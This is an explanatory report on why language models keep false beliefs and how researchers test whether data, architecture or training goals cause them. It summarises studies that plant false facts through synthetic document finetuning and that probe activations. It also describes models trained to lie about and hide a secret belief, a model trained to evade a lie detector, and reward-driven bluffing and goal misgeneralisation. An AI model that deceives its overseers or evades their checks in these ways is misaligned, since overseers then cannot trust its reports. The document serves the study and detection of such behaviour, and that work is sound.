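# Why language models keep false beliefs, and how to tell whether data, architecture or goals are the cause

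## False beliefs in language models and their proposed causes

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. These models answer most questions about well-known facts correctly, but some of their errors persist. In these cases, the model gives the same false answer however the user words the question, gives arguments for it when challenged, and draws further conclusions from it.

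In autumn 2025, several leading models wrongly stated that there is a seahorse emoji. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* recounts two explanations from the researcher Theia Vogel. One is that many people misremember such an emoji, so the models' training text contains the mistake. The other is that models can make the mistake without learning it from that text, because the emoji set has so many other sea animals that a seahorse is a reasonable guess, for people as much as for models. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* attributes the human mistake to the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. Both of Vogel's explanations predict the same wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which is right.

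### How a claim gets into a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

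A neural network computes the probabilities. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second operation transforms the result. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine what the layers do.

Training sets the parameters in two main stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network that continues "to be or not to" with "the". The update makes "the" less probable and "be" more probable. These adjustments depend only on how well the network predicted the text, not on whether the text is true. Post-training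 then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using examples of good answers and rewards for answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer.

Olmo 3, a model with a published training recipe, illustrates how much text each stage of training uses. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter version, plus 150 billion in two intermediate stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion for post-training, under one percent of the total. The text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the parameters hold little or no information about later events.

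In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of an earlier OLMo model and added passages about invented things, such as a Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Each exposure immediately raised the probability the model gave to the invented claim. The gain faded over the following steps unless the passage was repeated, in which case the gains accumulated. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains than paraphrase but also faster forgetting. The model therefore learned fiction the same way it learns facts, and its retention depended on how often the text recurred. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same dependence for real facts, whose frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls them. *Facts in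 Stats* (2025) reports experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if their training text had phrased it in several different ways.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual account of how models store and recall facts. Attention gathers the pieces of a name at the name's last token. Later layers work roughly like a lookup table with that name as the key, and a final attention step picks out the relevant attribute. Zucchet and colleagues trained small networks on made-up biographies and found that as soon as a network learned facts about particular people, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data.

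### What counts as a persistent false belief

In this report, a false belief is a false claim that a model asserts, reasons from and acts on as it does with facts it has learned. For comparison, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also direct a traveller to Paris if asked how to get to the capital. The definition is functional and implies nothing about experience. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar notion. A false belief is persistent if it survives rewording, repeated sampling, challenge and contrary evidence. Its *belief depth* is how thoroughly it survives them, which needs separate tests.

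Many errors do not reflect false beliefs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The model was guessing and had no belief about the date. Shanahan and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for distinguishing the two cases, which is that regenerated answers vary widely if the model is making something up but stay much the same if its weights encode wrong information.

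High confidence in a wrong answer is another sign of a false belief, though it is hard to measure consistently. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrong answer a delusion when the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers. Delusions were harder to correct than ordinary errors, both by fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) and by asking the model to reconsider. But the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's errors on a trivia test that counted as delusions ranged from 20% to 69%, depending on the measure of confidence.

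Role-play can also look like false belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that actors knowingly say false things and expect the audience to understand that it is fiction. When a model plays a flat-earther on request, what it says in that role is not evidence of what it believes.

That leaves lies, and here a distinction from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, does most of the work. They define three properties:

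- A system is *truthful* if whatever it states is true.
- It is *honest* if it believes whatever it states.
- It is *undeluded* if whatever it believes is true.

When a system asserts something false, it has a false belief, is being dishonest, or both. A statement is *untruthful* if it is false and *dishonest* if it doesn't match what the speaker believes, so a dishonest statement can be true by accident. A lie in the everyday sense is a dishonest statement that is also meant to make the listener believe it.

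Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). However, some of the apparent lies may be role-play, since *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* found that larger, newer models rate most of the honesty benchmark's scenarios as unconvincing.

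### The candidate causes

A false belief in a language model usually has three competing explanations: the data contained or implied the falsehood, the network could not learn or express the truth, or training gave the model a reason to say something false. Each has to be split into more specific explanations before anyone can test it.

People use "contamination" for several faults in the data. *Data contamination* means false or misleading claims in the training text, which the model then learns. *Missing or outdated text* is a different fault, since every sentence may have been true when it was written. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model that names France as World Cup champion because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an extreme case, a model called talkie that was trained only on text from before 1931.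 *Benchmark leakage* means that test questions or answers got into the training text. It normally makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is, so it mainly makes false beliefs harder to diagnose. A model may recite the correct answer to a leaked question and still reason from the falsehood elsewhere.

An *architectural limit* is an error caused by the network's design. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Kalai and colleagues say one difficulty is that the network receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and gets the correct answer, 1.

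A fourth candidate cause is the *statistical limit*, which covers errors that any learner would tend to make from the same data. Many errors that look like design defects are of this kind. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces such errors even when the training text is error-free, whatever the architecture. Where facts have no pattern, as with birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can escape this bound by answering "I don't know", so the theorem does not make false answers inevitable in a finished assistant. Guesses about birthdays also don't usually persist. But where the data have a pattern and the truth is an exception to it, any sensible learner will make the same mistake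 every time. Vogel's second explanation of the seahorse describes an error of this kind.

The third explanation, misaligned goals, covers at least two ways training can go wrong. One is *reward misspecification*, in which training rewards a behaviour its designers did not want. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for such scores get models that bluff.

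In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model trained with the right reward learns a different goal that also earned that reward during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training the coin is at the end of the level, and the agent learns to head for the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the model have the abilities needed for the intended goal, since otherwise the failure is one of capability. Its language-model example involves no reward. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was shown ten example dialogues in which the computer had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?" before it answered 8, so it could add but had learned to ask a question first.

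In *deliberate deception*, a model has the correct answer but asserts a false one because of the effect on the listener. Either kind of faulty training could produce this behavior. Strictly, it is not a false belief, because the model doesn't believe what it asserts. But goals can also create real false beliefs. Evans and colleagues warn of "strategic delusion", which can occur when training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, because a model can satisfy both by believing the falsehood.

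### What it means to call one of them the cause

A model's belief is a product of its data, its architecture and its training objective (what training rewards). One of these is a cause of the belief if changing it while holding the others fixed would remove the belief. The change must be specific. Deleting all the training text would remove any belief, so blaming the data is uninformative unless the text responsible is identified. The tester must also hold the surrounding software and the conversation fixed. According to CSET, users saw DeepSeek-R1 refuse to criticise China's ruling party, but the refusals vanished when people downloaded the weights and ran them directly.

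Nothing in the definition limits a belief to one cause. Imagine two towns, Marén, a port, and Maren, which lies far inland. The training text has a thousand pages on the port and ten on the inland town, all of them accurate. The software that splits text into tokens drops accents, so the network sees one name. The resulting model says that inland Maren is a port, says so in every rewording, and plans shipping routes through it. Now change one thing at a time:

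| | Text covers both towns | Text covers only inland Maren |
|---|---|---|
| Accents dropped | "Maren is a port" (false) | "Maren is inland" |
| Accents kept | "Maren is inland" | "Maren is inland" |

Either keeping the accents or removing the pages on Marén removes the false belief, so data and architecture are both causes, even though the text contains no false sentence. Each change removes the whole error, so each factor would account for 100% of it, and the shares would add up to 200%. A fifty-fifty split would be arbitrary and wouldn't help an engineer decide which change to make. Percentages make sense only where effects add, for example if one repair cuts an error rate by ten points, another by five, and the two together by fifteen.

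The definition can also miss causes. Suppose a mistaken gazetteer lists inland Maren as a port and is copied across the web often enough to cause the error by itself. Keeping the accents would then leave the false belief in place, and so would deleting the gazetteer. Changing one factor at a time would wrongly rule out both causes, so the tester has to change them together.

Real cases often have more than one cause. CSET attributes a strange preoccupation with goblins in GPT models, in April 2026, to two post-training processes that compounded each other. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of false output by stage (data, training and use) but lets the categories overlap because causes often combine.

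### Why the diagnosis matters

Each cause needs a different repair, and choosing the wrong one can waste a great deal of work. Correcting the training text does not help a network whose tokens hide the letters in a word; it needs different tokens or room to spell the word out. Outdated text calls for newer documents, while a statistical limit calls for more text on the exceptions or for allowing the model to say "I don't know". To discourage bluffing, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9, an error loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only when confidence is above 90%. Goal misgeneralisation calls for more varied training, including situations where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour. General improvement may make this problem worse. *The Alignment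 Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a system with a wrong goal and better planning pursues that goal more competently.

Repairs can damage a model's other knowledge as well. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on new people quickly corrupted what it had stored about the old ones, and *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) lists similar findings for continued pretraining that does not replay earlier text. A repair can also seem to work when it hasn't. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained twenty facts into a model one after another. Repeatedly trained statements that the model could no longer use to answer questions still kept a median 69% of the log-probability they had gained. A false belief that no longer appears in a model's answers may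 likewise still be in its weights.

All this suggests an order for the tests. Researchers would first test whether the model believes the claim or only outputs it, since output without belief points towards rewards and goals. They would then check whether the model also holds the correct answer, which would rule out an inability to learn it. Next they would search the training data, then test for statistical and architectural limits, and then for faulty rewards and wrong goals. They would test for intent last, since deception presupposes that the model knew the claim was false. Any of these tests can mislead, so researchers need to measure how often they do by running them on planted-cause models, in which a falsehood has been produced by a known route. They can then use the tests on cases whose cause nobody planted, such as the models that deny the current date.

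## Testing whether the model believes the falsehood or only says it

A model that keeps repeating a falsehood may not believe it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) considers a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model might now believe the claim. It might still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. Or it might have learned the reply as a conditioned reflex, with no internal sense that it is false. The model answers "green" in all three cases, so we cannot distinguish them by asking what colour the sky is.

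If the model states the falsehood without believing it, either as a lie or as a reflex, that suggests the cause is post-training, which may have rewarded the reply or made it automatic through repetition.

### What a belief has to do

Economists can measure people's beliefs with bets. If a person can have a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and picks the first, they think P is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that bets don't work on a language model, which cannot collect the money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that does the work of a belief. They set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

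- *Accuracy.* It marks as true the things the model can be expected to know, such as that Paris is in France.
- *Coherence.* Its verdicts fit together. Rewording a claim leaves the verdict alone, and adding "not" reverses it.
- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- *Use.* The model relies on it when producing its output.

A method for finding a model's false beliefs should be accurate on settled facts, such as the capital of France, because these show whether the method works. If it gets them wrong, its readings on disputed claims can't be trusted.

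Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with the example of a person going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using that representation.

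Some critics argue that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training selects for with how the trained system works. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things. Whether a network also tracks the truth is an empirical question.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding standard for belief. Under his *intentional stance*, we attribute a belief to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, whatever happens inside it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses "belief" in a similar way, as shorthand for the combined results of behavioural tests and internal readings. Both kinds of test are worth running because each can reveal errors in the other.

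### Does the model use the claim, and does it defend it?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) turned these standards into tests of belief depth that cover generality, robustness and internal representations. One of the falsehoods they planted in models was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

Generality is whether the model applies the claim where nobody has mentioned it. Slocum and colleagues test it at three distances:

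- A *downstream task* is a job for which the claim matters, such as writing the code for a smart oven.
- A *causal implication* question asks about a consequence of the claim, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs around its ovens.
- A *Fermi estimate* is a back-of-the-envelope calculation that the claim would change. A bakery's maintenance budget, for instance, depends on how long its ovens last, and so on how hot they run.

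A second model judges whether each reply better fits the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discard ambiguous replies. Someone investigating the seahorse emoji could build similar tests, for example by asking for a program that draws an aquarium in emoji.

Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim under pressure. The baseline is its answer to an open question, and three tests then add pressure. In the self-scrutiny test, the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) tells the model that its recent training contained something false and to answer from common sense and first principles. In the critique test, the model reads a passage that assumes the claim and has to find what is false in it. In the debate test, a second model spends four turns pointing out contradictions that the claim creates.

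### Planting falsehoods to see which tests work

To find out what these tests measure, Slocum and colleagues needed falsehoods whose origin they knew. They planted 24, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters. The falsehoods fell into four classes according to how much the model already knew against them:

| Class | Example | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
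| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

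The researchers compared three ways of planting a falsehood in a model. The first was *prompting*, in which Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to make the falsehood convincing and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The second was *direct editing* with a method called AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model links a subject to a different object, such as 450°F instead of 350°F.

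The third was *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents that take the claim to be true. The recipe has four steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then draft the documents and revise them.
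3. Put a marker in front of each document and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without this step the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the model to predict the text, as in pretraining, but leave the marker out of what it learns to predict.

The model usually adopted the false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 of the documents, which averaged about 500 tokens each. When Slocum and colleagues replaced these varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but applied the claim much less elsewhere, a difference that a test using only direct questions would not have detected.

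Direct editing did poorly on nearly every test, often planting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Prompting and SDF both passed the generality tests, except on some egregious claims. But prompted models often gave the claim up when told to scrutinise it or when they faced a debate. SDF models usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent with details from the synthetic documents. Reasoning for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference to a second SDF model, Qwen3-32B. Egregious claims, however, often failed under scrutiny.

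So a model can apply a falsehood widely without holding it firmly. A further control supports this. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend the false claim was true, it did well on open questions, but its score dropped once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Telling belief from pretence therefore depends largely on the self-scrutiny test.

After SDF, the inverse-cube model used the false law to solve physics problems, and false beliefs about gravity also affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to critique a passage that stated the law, the model correctly identified it as false. A tester who used only one of these tasks could have concluded either that the model believed the law or that it didn't, depending on the task. For such a model, listing the contexts in which the falsehood appears is more informative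 than giving a yes or no.

### Why giving way is weak evidence

A model that drops a claim under pressure may still believe it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would abandon facts that nobody doubts they have learned. They pressed each of eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 to accept that 2 + 2 = 5, the Earth is flat, evolution is false, the Moon landing was fake and Barcelona is the capital of Spain.

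The pressure contained no evidence for any of these falsehoods. Some of it was personal, such as an appeal to friendship or trust. Some was philosophical. The tester got the model to concede that its convictions were only statistical products of its training, then argued that it could not be sure of the particular fact. All the older models eventually endorsed the falsehoods or suspended judgement, typically within three to eight turns. The newer ones resisted the personal appeals better, but Sokol and colleagues still found an approach that worked on each of them. They ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any run, so the result shows that a model can give way but does not measure how often.

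Sokol and colleagues conclude that the tested facts do not work as core beliefs, which a thinker protects even when it can't answer an argument against them. They also acknowledge that a model might give way because it is accommodating the user, following instructions or pretending without saying so. GPT-4o accepted a flat Earth under pressure and, minutes later in the same conversation, reasoned fluently from that claim, describing how the sun moves over the Earth like a lamp crossing a ceiling.

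Each test of whether a suspected false belief generalizes needs a fresh conversation, because a model will build on almost anything it has already agreed to. Tests of whether the belief survives pressure need a comparison with a well-established fact. If a model gives up the falsehood after four turns, but also gives up the claim that the Earth is round after four turns, the result doesn't show that it held the falsehood any less firmly than the fact.

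### Reading belief from the activations

Researchers can also look inside the network with a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that they train on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The training starts with several hundred or more statements with known answers, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". The researcher feeds each one to the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because that token has received information from all the earlier ones. The result is a long list of numbers, h. A common kind of probe computes

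p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is another list of numbers of the same length and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. If this works on statements and subjects that the probe has not seen, then w marks a *truth direction* in the activations. The researcher can then apply the probe to the suspect claim. The probe never receives the words themselves.

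Slocum and colleagues gave such a probe pairs of statements, one matching the planted falsehood and one matching the truth. After SDF, the probe tended to classify the falsehood as true and the truth as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompting produced similar results, even though prompted models often dropped the claim under scrutiny. Anyone relying on a standard probe would therefore have mistaken the effect of a convincing prompt for belief.

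They then ran a harder test. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained linear probes to find any direction that separates planted falsehoods from truths. They tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those set after the training cutoff and three of the five set before it. Linear probes could not distinguish the missed falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

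However, the probe flagging a planted falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference. They had included planted true facts partly to stop the probe from just detecting synthetic text, but that control cannot remove every difference between the two sets.

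Nobody trains language models to label statements as true or false, but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a truth direction exists because it helps models predict text in which falsehoods cluster. In a collection of news articles, they found that two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were distributed at random. A model that keeps track of having just read a false statement can therefore predict the next statement better.

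They tested the idea with a very small network. Each training sequence had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in a country and its capital followed by a person and their nationality. In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. When there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading reduces the network's average error on the second attribute by

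H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ) bits.

The gain peaks at one bit, when half the sequences are true. In one experiment, the network memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear separation between true and false appeared only after about 7,500. The network compares the attribute it predicts with the one in its input. When they match, the two signals partly cancel and leave a smaller total. A rescaling step then makes true and false sequences separable by a linear probe.

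### Truth, or what people usually say?

The main objection to truth probes is that they may have learned to detect some other property that coincides with truth. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, for example, the "true" attribute is the one that most often appears with the subject in the training data. A probe has to be trained on statements whose answers are settled, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that in any such set, truth coincides with other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners or being easy to check online.

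Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already shown a probe failing in this way. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method on a 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Probes trained on other subjects classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell below chance, to between 37% and 41%. Further training that included the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies raised it only to between 53% and 60%. The below-chance scores suggest that the probes were responding to something like the familiar combination of "earth", "orbit" and "sun", regardless of whether the sentence was true.

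A probe meant to detect what a model believes may instead track how often people say something. This matters for false beliefs because many falsehoods are popular. A model may have read thousands of times that people use only ten percent of their brains and also have learned that this is a myth. Such a probe would wrongly report that the model believes the myth.

One partial solution is to include negations and other logical combinations in the probe's training data, though Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the truth direction can differ between plain and negated statements. Another, which they also tried, is to alter the activations along the supposed truth direction and see whether the model's answers change. A change is evidence that the model uses what the probe found, but it doesn't fully establish what the representation means.

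Sturgeon and colleagues tried a third approach in their study of role-play. They built one probe for truth and another to separate falsehoods that a historical character would have accepted from ones the character would have rejected. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles (a cosine of −0.003), so the truth probe was not just detecting what the character would say. They acknowledge that the truth probe may still track coherence or likelihood.

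A tester investigating one claim can check the probe by running it on some popular misconceptions that the model rejects in every behavioural test. If the probe classifies them as true, it is measuring popularity, and the tester should disregard its result for the suspect claim.

### Words the model does not write

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured the model's internals in a different way. SDF requires a new training run for every falsehood, and they wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in a labelled field of its system prompt. Their method, *prompt-conditioned SDF*, trains a model on synthetic documents about many false facts. Before each document, the field states the false fact that the document is about. They then tested the model on facts it never saw in training.

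Their main measure is the *belief rate*, the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unseen facts, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The belief was weaker under push-back than one produced by ordinary SDF on the same fact.

A high belief rate could still mean that the model has learned to obey the field without mentioning it. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, a linear map that approximates how activations at a chosen middle layer affect the network's final layer. Applying the map to an activation, followed by the network's own output step, produces a ranked list of words associated with that activation, including words the model never writes. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten were falsity words such as "wrong" and "mistaken",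 in English or Chinese. More of these words should appear in the list if the model is repeating something it takes to be false.

At the point where the models had just finished reading the fact, the average counts were as follows:

| Model | Fact it read | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | The falsehood it was trained on | 0.006 |
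| SDF | A falsehood planted in another model | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, not seen in training | 0.013 |

Comparing the lens count between models gives results that agree with their behaviour. After two rebuttals, the original model still asserted a false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. But within the prompt-conditioned model, the count did not predict which facts would survive the rebuttals (a correlation of 0.03). Training had also reduced the count for false statements outside the labelled field, from 1.74 to about 0.3. The lens is therefore better at comparing two models than at judging one claim in one model, and a diagnosis usually requires judging a single claim.

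Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting as if the fact were true and never mentioning the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched ordinary SDF. They warn that this result is harder to trust because the reward was nearly the same as the measure. The model may have learned to hide where it got the fact without believing it any more deeply. In one failed run, the model almost stopped reasoning and scored a perfect belief rate of 1.0. Results also depended on model size. A 27-billion-parameter model acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the prompt.

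Readings of a model's internal knowledge can have the same problem. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to evade such a reading, and recommends using these readings alongside other checks.

### Role-play that stays on the surface, and role-play that does not

Post-training gives assistants a character, and taking on a character can lead a model to make false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether models come to believe what their characters believe. They used 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and wrote false statements that each character's contemporaries would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. They matched these with other false statements on the same topics, which the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, any difference in how a model treats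 them can't be due to one set being true.

The lightest methods were a system prompt and a list of biographical facts in the conversation. *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 questions with in-character answers. *Open Character Training* first trained the model to match a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on texts in which the character describes itself. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also tested *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly across many subjects.

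To test robustness, the researchers wrote the false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagree. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe shift is how far the training moved false claims on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

| Training | Probe shift | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
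|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the probe shift is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, but the other two figures cover a wider range of false statements, so the row is not exactly comparable with the others.

Models fine-tuned to adopt a persona gave the character's identity in 98% of answers, yet they mostly withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. In 65% of cases, the same models defended claims that were true and accepted in the character's time, so they were not simply giving way to any challenge. A pressure test needs this kind of comparison, and here it is good evidence that the models stated the character's false beliefs without holding them.

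The results in Open Character Training are harder to explain as role-play. The models defended the character's falsehoods in most cases, but they defended matched falsehoods, which the character would have rejected, only 13.5% of the time. They also became more likely to deny modern truths. Role-play can therefore explain a falsehood that comes from a prompt or a little fine-tuning, but training a model thoroughly to take on a character may also give it some real false beliefs.

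The probe score only weakly predicted whether a persona model would defend an individual statement. The chance that it would was about 7% when the score was one standard deviation below average and about 27% when it was one above.

Prompting barely moved the probe's results in this study but often reversed them in the study by Slocum and colleagues. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of this apparent disagreement. Slocum and colleagues selected prompts that made a specific falsehood as convincing as possible, while a model told to play Darwin can still regard Darwin as mistaken. The two teams also scored their probes differently.

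### When the tests disagree

If a model asserts a claim, applies it in unrelated tasks, defends it as firmly as it defends comparable true claims, and represents it as true, there is little reason not to call the claim a belief. In real cases, models often meet only some of these conditions.

When a model's statements conflict with its behavior, its unprompted use of a claim is usually better evidence of what it believes. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a secret belief about the user's gender and to deny having it. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one model used feminine forms for the speaker, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. If a model instead gives a false answer to direct questions but never relies on it elsewhere, the answer looks more like a reflex than a belief, and the first cause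 to suspect is a narrow set of training examples that drilled it in.

If a model repeats a false claim across many tasks but drops it under scrutiny, it may be role-playing or obeying a prompt, provided that it maintains comparable true claims under the same scrutiny. The next things to examine are the system prompt, the assistant's trained character and what training rewarded. If the model repeats the false claim in answer to some kinds of question but corrects it in answer to others, as the inverse-cube model did, it has probably stored the correct answer too, which the next set of tests can check.

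Results are hardest to interpret when a probe and the model's behaviour conflict. For example, a model might apply a claim everywhere and defend it while a truth probe classifies the claim as false. The model could be lying, but the probe is the first thing to doubt. Sturgeon and colleagues found whole categories of statements that misaligned models strongly endorsed although the probe's output hardly changed.

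Detectors built to catch lies have also performed poorly. Cooney and colleagues tested several on models prompted to lie and on 13 models they had trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, where guessing gives 0.5. Two earlier detectors, one that reads activations and one that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions, fell from 0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.52 and 0.50 on the trained ones. A new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate model that read the lying models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

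The method behind these numbers is circular, because checking a lie detector requires models known to believe the opposite of what they say, and establishing that is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. When only the probe indicates a lie, it is sensible to treat the claim as a belief for now, because the model behaves as if it believes it, while still considering deception a possible cause.

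## Checking whether the model also holds the correct answer

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. A language model can similarly give a false answer when its weights also contain the true one. If a tester can show that the weights contain the true answer, the training text probably included it and the network was able to learn it, so the tester still has to find out why the model doesn't give it.

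### Asking for the answer in other ways

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's errors by whether the model has the correct answer stored and by how certain it is of the wrong one. The paper tests three small open models (Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on two public collections of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether a model knew an answer by asking it each question six times. On one run the model always took the most probable next token, and on the other five it drew tokens with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. On TriviaQA the models got all six right for about 66% of questions and none right for about 30%. On Natural Questions the figures were roughly 32% and 63%. The researchers took six correct answers to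 mean the model knew the answer and none to mean it didn't, and set aside the few questions in between.

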